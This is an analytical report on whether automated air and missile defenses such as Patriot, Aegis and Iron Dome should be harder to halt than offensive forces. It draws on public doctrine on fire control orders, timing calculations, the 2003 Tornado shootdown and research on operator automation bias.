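# Should automated air and missile defenses be harder to halt than offensive forces?

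## What a halt is, and why air defense may be different

Air and missile defenses are weapons that destroy aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones in flight. In many of them, a computer finds the target, works out where it is going and, in some settings, launches a missile at it unless a person halts the attack. A halt is any order, switch or automatic rule that stops a weapon system from starting or completing an attack. Armed forces have to decide how easy a halt should be to use, and they can make it too easy or too hard.

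A defense may fire at something that is not attacking anyone, such as a friendly jet or an airliner (a wrong shot), or someone may stop it while a real attack is arriving (a wrong halt). On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) recount how an attack drone struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, on 28 January 2024, just as a friendly drone was returning. The attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40, and nobody fired an interceptor (a weapon that destroys incoming missiles or drones) at the attack drone. They mention no order to stop,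 so this was not a wrong halt, but a wrong halt would cost lives in the same way.

### The rule for attacking forces

Offensive forces are usually made hard to launch and easy to stop. This is the stop-launch asymmetry, in which many people may stop the force but few may launch it. American land-based nuclear missiles are the standard example. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that after the President gives the order, the two members of a launch crew must turn a key and a set of switches at the same moment. That produces one "launch vote", and a missile needs votes from two separate crews to launch.

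Mistakenly halting an attack is usually easier to correct than mistakenly launching one. If a commander calls off a strike on an airfield by mistake, the airfield will usually still be there tomorrow, and the commander can order the strike again. But nobody can undo a strike launched by mistake. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whom the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites, estimated that the land-based missiles would fire within about two minutes of receiving the order, and noted that nobody can then reverse it. So a planner in doubt should prefer to risk a mistaken halt, which leaves the option of striking later.

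Even nuclear forces follow this rule only in part. Wiese points out that the voting arrangement that keeps one crew from launching alone also lets several launch centers override a center that tries to block an authorized launch. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the President's order, so the many people who may stop a launch may stop only an unauthorized one. Delay can also be dangerous. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and Cold War planners wanted the President to be able to launch before most of the attacking warheads had landed, since a force that waited might not survive to retaliate. The asymmetry depends on being able to give the order again later, which some attacks would make impossible.

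### The argument for turning the rule around

Air defense rarely offers a second chance to fire after a halt, because an interceptor is useless once the warhead has landed. On this view, a wrong halt in defense resembles a wrong launch in offense. Neither can be undone, so the system should guard against wrong halts by making a halt harder to trigger.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, offers a civilian parallel. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because stopping it generally makes the riders safer. In a chemical plant, the running process controls heat and pressure that an abrupt halt can release, so American law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators. An air defense is more like the plant than the escalator, but only during an attack. A plant is dangerous to stop whenever it is running, whereas a battery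 may stand ready for weeks with nothing hostile in the air, and halting it then does no harm.

The strongest supporters of this argument are people planning for very large attacks. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, needs command systems that decide without human input. General Michael Guetlein, who manages the program, is more moderate. He says it can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, reply that this describes an adjustable level of automation without settling who adjusts it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years, mostly warns about automation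 in *Patriot Wars*, but he also gives the argument some support. He accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm human operators, and that a crew that trusts the system too little can restrict it when autonomy is most needed.

An obvious objection to making air defenses harder to halt is that they also kill the wrong people, and those deaths are just as final. An offensive force can usually recover from a mistaken halt but not from a mistaken strike, which is reason enough to favor halting. In air defense, neither mistake is recoverable, so the case for harder halts has to rest on how likely each one is and how many people it would kill.

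Both depend on what is in the sky. American Patriot units went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks. According to Defense Science Board figures cited by Brookings, the first 30 days brought nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties, nearly all of them friendly. In those conditions, even a low rate of misidentification mostly endangers friendly pilots. If hundreds of missiles attacked while every friendly aircraft was on the ground, most objects in the sky would be hostile. The inversion argument seems right for that raid but wrong for most of the Iraq campaign, though the same battery might face both situations in one week.

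### One engagement, from detection to assessment

Three systems come up repeatedly in this report. Patriot is a truck-mounted system used by the U.S. Army and several allied militaries. It defends places such as airfields, ports and parts of cities against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles on many American and allied warships. It defends the ship and others nearby against aircraft and anti-ship missiles, and some of these ships can also fire at ballistic missiles. Iron Dome is an Israeli system that protects towns against short-range rockets, shells and drones. Its computer predicts where a rocket will land and normally doesn't fire an interceptor at one headed for open ground. This automatic rule for withholding fire is a halt in the sense used here, even though no person intervenes.

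An engagement begins when a radar *detects* a returned signal. A computer or an operator has to evaluate the signals before they become a *track*, the system's running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine manual replaced by a new edition in 2023, defines a track as a digital representation of an object, but interference can produce a track when no object is there.

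The next step is to *identify* the object, and the two errors arise largely here. The best-known tool is identification friend or foe, or IFF. The battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the right reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a transponder or receiver can fail, as one or the other did with the Tornado. Operators can also check where the object came from and whether it is keeping to an agreed route and height. Under the American doctrine, they may assume that an aircraft that breaks those rules is hostile if nothing else identifies it.

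Aegis and Patriot can assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that this can lighten the crew's workload and speed up identification in a crowded sky. They also warn that the same function can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or "inadvertent protection for the enemy". The problem is far from solved. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon was seeking AI in September 2026 to reduce confusion in identifying threats.

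Someone must then *decide* whether to fire on the target. The power to make that decision is called engagement authority, and in the 2017 doctrine it normally stays well above the firing unit for enemy aircraft but goes down to the unit for ballistic missiles. If the decision is yes, the launcher *fires*. The crew and the computer *guide* the interceptor toward a meeting point calculated before launch, sending corrections by radio until the interceptor's own radar takes over near the end. A Patriot operator can still abort the interceptor in flight, which nobody can do with a Minuteman. Finally, the crew *assesses* whether the target was destroyed, and may fire again if it wasn't and there is time.

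How a halt works at the deciding step depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes targets and a person, whom engineers describe as "in the loop", must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at qualifying targets unless a person, now "on the loop", stops it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes on-the-loop engagements as going ahead for as long as the human stays passive.

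So a crew that hesitates or looks away halts the shot in semi-automatic mode but lets it go ahead in automatic mode. To make wrong halts rarer in semi-automatic mode, an army would have to make approval easier. The idea of a harder veto applies only to automatic mode, where the veto is already fragile. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that a person overriding such a weapon has very little time, and calls for guidelines on when to override it.

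Since the Iraq shootdowns, the U.S. Army has set the mode by type of target. According to the Army manual that Brookings quotes, Patriot crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides to fire, but typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. Some in the industry want the system to do more of the work while people supervise it and can step in. Defense One (2025) quoted one speaker who thought AI could cut the number of people needed for fire control from a dozen to two.

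### What "harder to trigger" can mean

A proposal to make halts harder could be any of four quite different rules, and they do not cost the same.

Making a halt harder could mean requiring a higher rank to order it. California's refinery rules work somewhat like this. Perez notes that any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge orders it. In air defense, getting approval from a higher rank can take too long. After a second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the U.S. Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, and Hawley judged that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this to be practical. That rule governed firing, but a request to halt would have to go up the same chain of command in the same short time.

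Making a system harder to halt could mean requiring more people to agree, which would apply the nuclear crews' two-vote rule to stopping. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery instead specifies a stop that a single human action can start. When a system in automatic mode is seconds from launch, requiring two people to agree may amount to having no halt at all.

A third possibility is that the halt covers fewer targets. A crew might be able to stop a shot at anything the system has labeled an aircraft, but not at anything labeled a ballistic or radar-hunting missile. Engineers can build this limit into the software beforehand, so it takes no time in the engagement, but it will be wrong whenever the label is wrong. Last, the halt could require stronger evidence than an operator's doubt, such as a valid IFF reply or a pilot's voice on the radio. This is meant to block mistaken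 halts while still allowing well-founded ones, but the evidence is likely to be missing for the aircraft that most needs a halt. Either of these last two rules could have failed to protect the Tornado's crew, whose jet was labeled a missile and whose IFF reply never got through.

Any of these rules can apply to a halt on a single target or on a whole system. A single-target halt protects one tracked object and leaves the rest of the defense working. If it is a mistake, one attacker gets past this battery, though another battery may still intercept it. A system-wide halt stops a whole battery, ship or network from firing at anything. If it is a mistake, it exposes people to whatever arrives until somebody lifts it, including attacks that no radar had detected when the halt was ordered. That suggests making a system-wide halt harder to order than a single-target one. But a single-target halt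 helps only if the crew knows which track is wrong. When the fault is in the radar or the software, every track is suspect, and stopping the whole battery may be the only safe course.

Whether a crew has the choice depends on the design. The Modern War Institute has described a control layer for autonomous weapons in which the amount of human approval an action needs is set by its stakes "rather than by a single global switch". By contrast, Patriot's automatic feature in 2003 was, in Hawley's words, "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. After the Tornado's loss, commanders who wanted a second look before any shot, to protect friendly aircraft, had to have their units put the launchers on standby. The system kept running in automatic mode, but it could not fire at any target, including a real threat, until someone returned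 a launcher to ready.

Networks will make the largest halts even larger. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* reports that Guetlein's first aim for Golden Dome is to connect the command systems of defenses that the services built separately. One order at the center of such a network could halt ship-based defenses and land batteries a continent apart.

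## The orders and switches that stop an engagement

A Patriot crew that doubts a target has several ways to call off the attack, but most of them will not save an aircraft once an interceptor is flying toward it. The U.S. Army's July 2016 manual *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense* lists the main orders as fire control orders. Each one governs a single engagement, whatever standing rules are in force. Higher air defense headquarters use these orders most, usually to step in when they have left their units to run their own engagements. They can send the orders by voice or as data, and some types of unit cannot use all of them.

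The manual has seven fire control orders. "Engage" means to destroy a target, and "cover" means to track a target and be ready to fire. The other five are orders to halt. One of them, "engage hold", exists only for Patriot and for Terminal High-Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles.

| Order | What it stops | How long it lasts | Interceptors already in flight | Who may give it |
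|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The engagement of one target, in an emergency | No limit given | The unit must divert or destroy them, if technically possible | Nobody named; usually a higher headquarters |
| Cease fire | Firing at one object, which the unit keeps tracking | No limit given | They continue to the target | Nobody named; usually a higher headquarters |
| Cease engagement | The firing sequence against one target | No limit given | They continue to the target | Nobody named; usually a higher headquarters |
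| Engage hold | Automatic fire at one target | No limit given; works only in automatic mode | They continue to the target | Nobody named |
| Stop fire | The unit's engagement sequence, because something inside the unit is unsafe | Until the unit corrects the problem | No rule given | Anyone in the unit who notices the problem |

In air defense, "hold fire" requires a crew to stop an interceptor already in flight, while "cease fire" only bars further launches. Headquarters normally order a cease fire to keep two units from shooting at the same aircraft. The target is still an enemy, so it makes sense to let the interceptor continue. But the two orders mean much the same thing in everyday English, and if someone calls "cease fire" because the target has turned out to be friendly, the interceptor will keep going and could kill the pilot.

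Crews can stop an engagement after firing only if the weapon allows it. A Patriot crew can send commands to an interceptor in flight, so they have some chance of steering it away or destroying it, though less as it nears its target. A soldier can't send commands to a Stinger, a shoulder-launched missile that homes in on heat, after firing it, and a gun crew can't call back its shells. With those weapons, a hold fire order has to arrive before the crew or soldier fires.

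### The halt that anyone may call

"Stop fire" has the widest reach of the five orders and is the easiest to give. Any member of the unit may call it, so a private who sees someone standing in front of a launcher doesn't have to persuade an officer first.

That seems to go against the idea that a halt should be harder to order the more it stops. But the Army allows this order only for a danger inside the unit, such as an equipment fault. The person nearest to the fault is likely to see it first and can recognize it without knowing anything about the target, and the engagement may continue once someone has fixed it. A soldier who merely suspects that the target is a friendly jet cannot use the order.

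A radar or software fault that produces false missile tracks is harder to classify. The fault is inside the unit, but most of the people in danger are outside it, in aircraft the computer has mistaken for missiles. The Army's definition doesn't make clear whether a junior operator could call "stop fire" in that case. It probably should allow this, since every track is then suspect.

Forces that attack targets on the ground or at sea can be halted with a broad order, "check fire." The U.S. Marine Corps' *Brevity* (2025), a list of radio code words that the American services share, defines it as an immediate pause in direct or indirect fire and notes that continuing may require coordination. The entry covers artillery, naval gunfire and air strikes on ground targets, but not fire from the surface at aircraft. Consistent with the stop-launch asymmetry, "check fire" stops firing in general and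 may take some effort to undo, while most of the air defense orders apply to one target and leave the unit free to shoot at the rest.

### What newer definitions have changed

The Army still relies on the 2016 manual. An announcement in Soldier Systems Daily shows that the Army's 2025 manual on countering drones refers readers to it. The 2025 code word list overlaps with the 2016 manual but words several of the halt orders differently.

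The most noticeable change is to "hold fire". Under the newer definition, units must stop firing at the target and "destroy missiles in flight". It omits the earlier reference to diverting missiles and the phrase "if technically possible". The new wording is more likely a shortened version of the old duty than a stricter one, though it is stricter if read literally. The list exists to keep radio messages short, and rewording an entry cannot add a self-destruct command to a missile built without one. The U.S. Marine Corps list also adds a note that a cease fire does not destroy missiles in flight, presumably because people confuse it with hold fire.

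The definition of "cease fire" has changed in a way that could accidentally turn an order about one target into a system-wide halt. In 2016 it meant not firing at "an airborne object" while continuing to track it. The 2025 entry begins "Stop firing, do not open fire" and mentions no particular object. A crew trained on the older wording would leave one target alone, but someone who knew only the newer wording might stop firing at everything. Speakers can prevent this by always naming the track.

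"Engage hold" and "stop fire" do not appear in the 2025 list. This is weak evidence that the Army has dropped them, because five services have little need to share a code word for either order. One applies to only two systems, and crews seldom transmit the other outside their own unit.

The list marks "hold fire" and "cease engagement" as having different meanings in NATO, but does not explain the difference. Patriot batteries from several countries may defend the same airspace, and it would be bad for their crews to discover during an engagement that they disagree about what happens to an interceptor in flight. The words for the standing rules differ too. Americans use "weapons" followed by a status to state what units may shoot at, while NATO uses the word to ask about remaining ammunition.

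An enemy could also use these words to stop an engagement that should continue. The words are public, and the U.S. Marine Corps warns that code words provide no security. The list includes "authenticate", which asks a speaker to answer a coded challenge, and "gingerbread", which warns that someone on the net may be imitating a friendly voice. A crew that hears "hold fire" from an unfamiliar speaker therefore has a reason to check, but the interceptor keeps flying while they do.

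### Standing rules and the self-defense exception

When nobody has given an order about a particular target, units follow their weapons control status, the standing rule on what they may fire at. It has three settings:

- *Weapons free:* the unit may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.
- *Weapons tight:* the unit may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile.
- *Weapons hold:* the unit may fire only in self-defense, or when a proper higher authority orders it to.

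The 2025 definitions are the same in substance. The settings matter most for an unidentified aircraft, such as one whose transponder has failed. Under weapons free, a battery may shoot it down, while under weapons tight it may do so only if the aircraft's speed, height or course meets the local criteria for calling it hostile. Weapons tight therefore does not protect a friendly aircraft that the system has wrongly labeled as an enemy.

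Commanders can set a weapons control status for a single weapon system, block of airspace or type of aircraft. They could, for example, put helicopters under weapons hold while leaving ballistic missiles under weapons free. This gives them a useful option between halting fire at one track and halting the whole battery.

Even weapons hold, the strictest of the three, does not stop all firing. Under the U.S. Army rules, when a unit is under attack, its right of self-defense takes precedence over every other engagement rule. Commanders are responsible for using all necessary means against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. The 2016 manual extends this to defending other forces nearby. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper on doctrine, says more cautiously that self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others" and that the special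 instructions for an operation normally settle the question.

Suppose a battery guarding a city is under weapons hold when two missiles arrive, one heading for the battery's radar and the other for an apartment building ten miles away. The crew can clearly fire at the first in self-defense. It is much less clear that they can fire at the second without an order, because the residents are neither part of the unit nor forces in its vicinity. If the hold was a mistake, the soldiers would be better protected than the city's residents.

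Because of the exception, tightening the standing rule to weapons hold cannot fully protect friendly aircraft from misidentification, even when the hold is justified. In 2003, a Patriot system labeled a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, which is a direct threat to a Patriot battery. A crew that believed such a label could fire in self-defense even under weapons hold.

Whether self-defense also overrides a fire control order is less clear. The Army counts fire control orders among its rules of engagement and places self-defense above all of them. On that reading, a crew ordered to "hold fire" on an aircraft could still shoot if the aircraft attacked them. The opposite rule would require soldiers to endure an attack because headquarters had misjudged a target, and an army seems unlikely to adopt it.

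### Switches and software limits

All of these orders leave the crew physically able to fire. A switch can take that ability away, even in self-defense. Armed forces publish far less about their switches than about their orders, so for some systems only the broad arrangement is public.

Aegis warships have a key-operated firing inhibit switch. In the inhibit position, it blocks all missile launches across the system, even if the computer has selected a target and is ready to fire. The radar keeps running and the tracks stay on the screens, so the crew can quickly restore the defense by turning the key back.

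In its automatic setting, the Aegis software also limits fire to tracks that match conditions the crew has entered beforehand, such as a certain speed, height and direction. By turning off one set of conditions, the crew can stop automatic fire at one class of target and leave the rest of the defense as it was.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defense against missiles, and the U.S. Army has a land-based version. When switched from automatic to manual mode, the gun still finds and tracks targets, but every engagement depends on someone being at the controls and reacting in time. Halting a burst doesn't stop the shells already in the air. In the land-based version, shells that miss destroy themselves after a certain distance to protect people below, but an operator can't make them do so earlier.

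Iron Dome's rule for ignoring rockets headed for open ground resembles a cease fire more than a hold fire, because it is meant to save interceptors for rockets that threaten populated areas, not to protect friendly aircraft. The rule can wrongly halt an engagement if the computer predicts that a rocket will land in an empty field but the rocket hits a house.

A Patriot crew loses much more by shutting down its radar than by inhibiting fire. With its launchers on standby, as in 2003, a battery can still track what is in the air. According to AFCENT, the U.S. Air Force command for the Middle East, the battery's one radar handles detection, identification, tracking and missile guidance. Without it, the battery's launchers (up to eight) are of little use. Shutting down the radar is also a poor way to save an aircraft, because an interceptor close to its target may already be using its own radar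 and could still hit the aircraft.

Most losses of protection are more routine than this. Commanders can stand a unit down for rest or maintenance, in coordination with the headquarters that control the air defense. Moving a battery also takes it out of action. A Patriot soldier quoted by AFCENT said it takes less than an hour to get moving and, after the drive, up to an hour to be ready to fire. These pauses also halt the whole system, and they last far longer than any halt a crew would order during an engagement, but commanders can schedule them and have another battery cover the gap.

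The Army does have one rule that favors staying alert. Its air defense warnings run from white (attack improbable) through yellow to red (attack imminent or under way). With approval from the area air defense commander, who runs air defense for the whole theater, a local commander may set a higher warning than the one in force, but not a lower one. A warning doesn't authorize anyone to fire, so setting one too high does little harm. Making it equally hard to stop a battery from firing would be a much bigger step.

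### Five tracks, one of them doubtful

Suppose a Patriot battery in automatic mode has five tracks, all of which the computer has labeled as ballistic missiles. Tracks 1 to 4 are missiles. Track 5 is coming in along a route that friendly jets use to return to base, and one of the three people in the control station doubts the label. The battery has already fired one interceptor each at tracks 1 and 5, and it is about to fire at tracks 2, 3 and 4.

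| Order | Track 5 (doubtful, interceptor in flight) | Track 1 (interceptor in flight) | Tracks 2, 3 and 4 (nothing fired yet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire on track 5 | No more shots; the crew diverts or destroys the interceptor if they can | Engagement continues | Automatic fire goes ahead |
| Cease fire on track 5 | No more shots, but the interceptor flies on; the radar keeps tracking | Engagement continues | Automatic fire goes ahead |
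| Cease engagement on track 5 | The firing sequence stops, but the interceptor flies on | Engagement continues | Automatic fire goes ahead |
| Engage hold on track 5 | The system cannot fire again automatically, but the interceptor flies on | Engagement continues | Automatic fire goes ahead |
| Stop fire | No more shots until the unit corrects the problem; no rule for the interceptor | No more shots until the unit corrects the problem; no rule for the interceptor | No shots until the unit corrects the problem |

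If an interceptor is already flying toward track 5 and the track turns out to be a friendly jet, "hold fire" is the only one of the four single-target orders that requires the crew to try to save it. The other three come too late. A few seconds earlier, before the launch, any of the four would have worked, and "engage hold" would have been the natural choice because it is meant to take one target out of the automatic sequence.

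"Stop fire" would be a bad choice here. It would leave three real missiles unopposed while it lasted, and it might not save the jet. It is also the wrong order, because the doubt is about the target and nothing in the battery is known to be unsafe. That changes if the operator notices that all five tracks appeared at the same instant, which would not happen in a real attack. The computer may then be generating false tracks, and protecting only track 5 would leave the battery firing at four others that might be friendly aircraft or might not exist.

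Putting every launcher on standby would have much the same effect on tracks 2, 3 and 4 as "stop fire", and would not affect the interceptor already flying toward track 5. Changing the status to weapons hold would be more selective but unhelpful, because the crew could still fire at any missile that threatened the battery itself but might have to ask for an order to fire at one heading toward the city.

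Unlike the wider halts, an order for a single target works only if someone names the right track. If the operator says "hold fire, track 4" but means track 5, the friendly jet, the crew will try to destroy any interceptor sent at track 4, a real missile, while the one chasing the jet flies on. That mistake could cause both a failed engagement and friendly fire, both of which the U.S. Army (2020) cites as reasons to keep close control of air defense fire.

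## How long a halt has, and whether a person can use it

The operator who doubts track 5 has to notice that something is wrong, decide that it matters and name the right track before the system fires or very soon afterward. The time available depends mainly on how far away the radar first detects the target and how fast the target is moving. The operator may have a minute or a few seconds against a missile skimming the sea toward a warship, and may have no time against the fastest missiles.

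### Working out the time before launch

Suppose that a ship's radar detects a missile at a distance *R*, and that the crew wants to destroy it no closer than *r*, because wreckage from a closer interception could still hit the ship. A missile flying at speed *v* covers the distance between those two points in (*R* − *r*)/*v* seconds. The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. An interceptor with an average speed of *u* needs *r*/*u* seconds to reach the meeting point, and the system needs a reaction time, *s*, to form a track, calculate an engagement and prepare the launcher. Whatever remains is the time for a decision, *W*:

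*W* = (*R* − *r*)/*v* − *r*/*u* − *s*

For illustration, let *R* be 25 km, *r* 2 km, *u* 900 meters per second and *s* 10 seconds. A radar 20 meters above the water can detect a missile flying 3 meters above the waves at about 25 km, beyond which the curve of the Earth hides it. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, needs about 77 seconds to cover the 23 km from *R* to *r*. Subtracting 2 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 10 for the system's reaction leaves about 64 seconds. At 1,000 meters per second, the missile needs only 23 seconds, and the same subtractions leave about 11. At about 1,880 meters per second, no time is left.

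The second missile is just over three times as fast as the first, but it leaves only a sixth as long to decide, because the system's reaction time stays the same. Cutting that reaction time from 10 seconds to 6 would add only 4 seconds. Earlier detection helps far more. If an aircraft overhead spotted the second missile at 100 km and the ship could use its data, the crew would have about 86 seconds to decide.

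*W* ends at the last useful moment to fire, but an automatic system with no built-in delay fires as soon as it is ready. The crew gets its 64 or 11 seconds only if someone has set the system to wait.

These two times are easy to confuse in published figures. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defense systems and records, where possible, how quickly each can go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The figure is about six seconds for several close-in weapons, the short-range guns and missiles that form a last line of defense, and 9 to 10 seconds for the Russian S-400, a long-range system. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate and abort an attack in six seconds. Their worry is justified when the system doesn't wait for the crew, who then have only those six seconds to stop the shot. But six seconds is roughly *s*, the time the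 machine needs, and when the system does wait, a quicker machine leaves people more time before the last useful launch. The figures are rough, since they come largely from manufacturers, defense ministries and the press, and Bode and Watts call their entries indicative.

All of this assumes one target. The S-400 can reportedly engage up to 36 at once. A supervisor with 64 seconds to check 36 tracks would have less than two seconds for each.

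### The time after launch

The crew has a second chance to halt the attack while the interceptor is in flight, but only if they can divert or destroy it. They can't do this with rounds fired by guns such as Phalanx.

Firing early makes this second period longer but gives up the first. The table compares the two missiles from the example.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
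| Time to decide before the last useful launch | 64 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight if it launches at the last moment | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight if it launches as soon as the system is ready | 18 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time to notice a miss and fire again after that early launch | 46 seconds | 3 seconds |

Waiting gives the crew more time in total, but it can take away the chance of a second shot. Against the slow missile, they can hold their first shot for 30 seconds and still have about 24 seconds to notice a miss and fire again. Against the fast one, a delay of about six seconds rules out a second shot even if they recognize the miss instantly. A commander facing fast missiles therefore has a good reason to let the system fire at once, and any halt then has to come within the eight seconds of flight.

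Armed forces sometimes expect crews to use that time. After a Patriot battery shot down an American jet in April 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. In his view, the crew had done what the Army trained them to do and probably never knew they had hit a friendly aircraft.

### Rockets, ballistic missiles and missiles still under power

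Other threats leave different amounts of time, and the crew has different things to decide.

Iron Dome mostly faces unguided rockets, which are slow for missiles but are fired from close by. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees to hit a town 10 km away is in the air for about 45 seconds, and one fired from 5 km away for about 32. If the system needs 10 seconds to detect the rocket and predict its path, and the interceptor needs 15 to reach it, an operator has about 20 seconds to act in the first case and 7 in the second. These numbers are illustrative, but with so little time, the computer has to sort the incoming rockets.

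The sorting is possible because an unguided rocket's path is predictable. Its motor burns out early in the flight, and after that only gravity and the air act on it. The radar measures the rocket's position repeatedly, and the computer fits a curve to those measurements and extends it to the ground. This gives an area where the rocket will probably land, which shrinks as more measurements come in. The computer compares this area with a map of defended places and normally plans an interception only if the rocket is likely to hit one of them.

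People make the most important choice before any rocket flies, when they decide which places go on the map. During an attack they have much less to do. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report, quoted by Bode and Watts, described the human role in systems such as Iron Dome and Phalanx as "accepting or overriding the computer's plan of action in a matter of seconds". In 2020, however, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that both systems seem to remain under meaningful human control, since they work within tight limits, target munitions and allow a person to override them.

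An operator can't check the predicted landing point in those seconds, and would probably do worse than the computer by trying. An override is more useful when the operator knows something that the map doesn't show. For example, the operator needs to cancel an automatic halt if soldiers have camped in a field mapped as empty, and to order a halt if a helicopter is about to cross the interceptor's path.

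Ballistic missiles are in the air for longer. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides for an MIT course, puts the flight of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and that of the longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven. It divides a Patriot engagement into about 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 for an officer to check the target and its predicted point of impact, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds before the interceptor is fired. Student slides are a weak source, but these figures fit a recent account from a much better-placed one, General Dan Caine, who was then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When Iran attacked Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025, the American Patriot crews expected to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail, according to *Second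 Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (Caine, 2025). Those two minutes had to cover the whole defense against a salvo, including the interceptors' flight.

Estimates of the time available in a single engagement can differ widely. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, put it at less than 10 seconds. The two estimates may count from different moments, perhaps one from when the track appeared and the other from when the computer labeled it a missile. In a minute, a crew could call another unit and ask about the track, but in 10 seconds they could do little except accept or reject the label.

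Space-based interceptors would attack a long-range missile during boost, while its motor is still burning. For a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, boost lasts roughly three minutes. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to detect the launch and establish a track, and the nearest interceptor is 500 km away and averages 5 km per second. Its flight takes 100 seconds, which leaves 40 seconds for a decision. If the nearest interceptor is 700 km away, no time is left. The time to decide therefore depends partly on how many interceptors a country puts in orbit, because with more of them, one is more likely to be close.

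In a 1987 law, which Hawley reproduces, Congress barred federal agencies from supporting command systems for strategic defense in the boost or post-boost phase that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The law thus allowed semi-automatic mode but not full automation. With 40 seconds to decide, the person with authority would already have to be at the console or on the line.

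### Watching a system that is usually right

Even a full minute helps an operator only if they are paying attention and understand what the system is doing. Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for monitoring an automated system and stepping in when necessary. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this, and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably.

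His evidence comes mainly from an investigation that began in 2004. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defense center, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry reports on the 2003 shootdowns, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley says the trouble started years before the war. Engineers had automated one function after another without working out which jobs this left for the crew, or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes mislabeled tracks, but the operators' training never covered this. The Army drilled crews in routines and often put inexperienced people in the most important seats.

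After a long run of correct results, a crew in this position is likely to stop checking them. Because the computer has been doing the work, the crew is also likely to lack a clear picture of the sky when something odd appears. They are slower to notice it, and then need more time to work out what is happening before they can act. In the worked example, a crew that needed 15 seconds to catch up could still halt a shot at the slow missile, but would be too late to halt one at the fast missile.

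The Army tried to fix some of this with new software and a larger command team, and tested both in 2006. The test crews still made too many of the errors that had led to the shootdowns, including engaging friendly aircraft. A decade later, Hawley reported that such errors still occurred when a test departed from its script. By then, crews learned to question the system's labels, but their training was not much longer.

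Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and he wrote this case study feeling that events had proved him right. It explains well how a crew can come to accept a wrong label, and the later tests make it hard to dismiss what happened in 2003 as bad luck. But it can't show how often a trained crew would miss a mistaken track. Hawley acknowledges that his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but weak at predicting how many or when.

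Patriot soldiers worry more about not fully understanding how the system works than about trusting it too much. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with 8 the worst. Not fully understanding the system averaged 6.9. Automation bias, which means accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought, averaged 3.0, the second lowest. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the danger of automation bias so heavily in training that they would not simply go along with the machine.

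That is encouraging, but people who trust a machine too much don't usually realize it. The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on the system, rated automation bias as a bigger problem than the other soldiers did, though the groups were too small for a proper statistical comparison. Several soldiers also pointed out that automation bias, despite its low ranking, is connected to the top-ranked problem. An operator who doesn't understand how a fault or a setting affects the display has no grounds for doubting what it shows.

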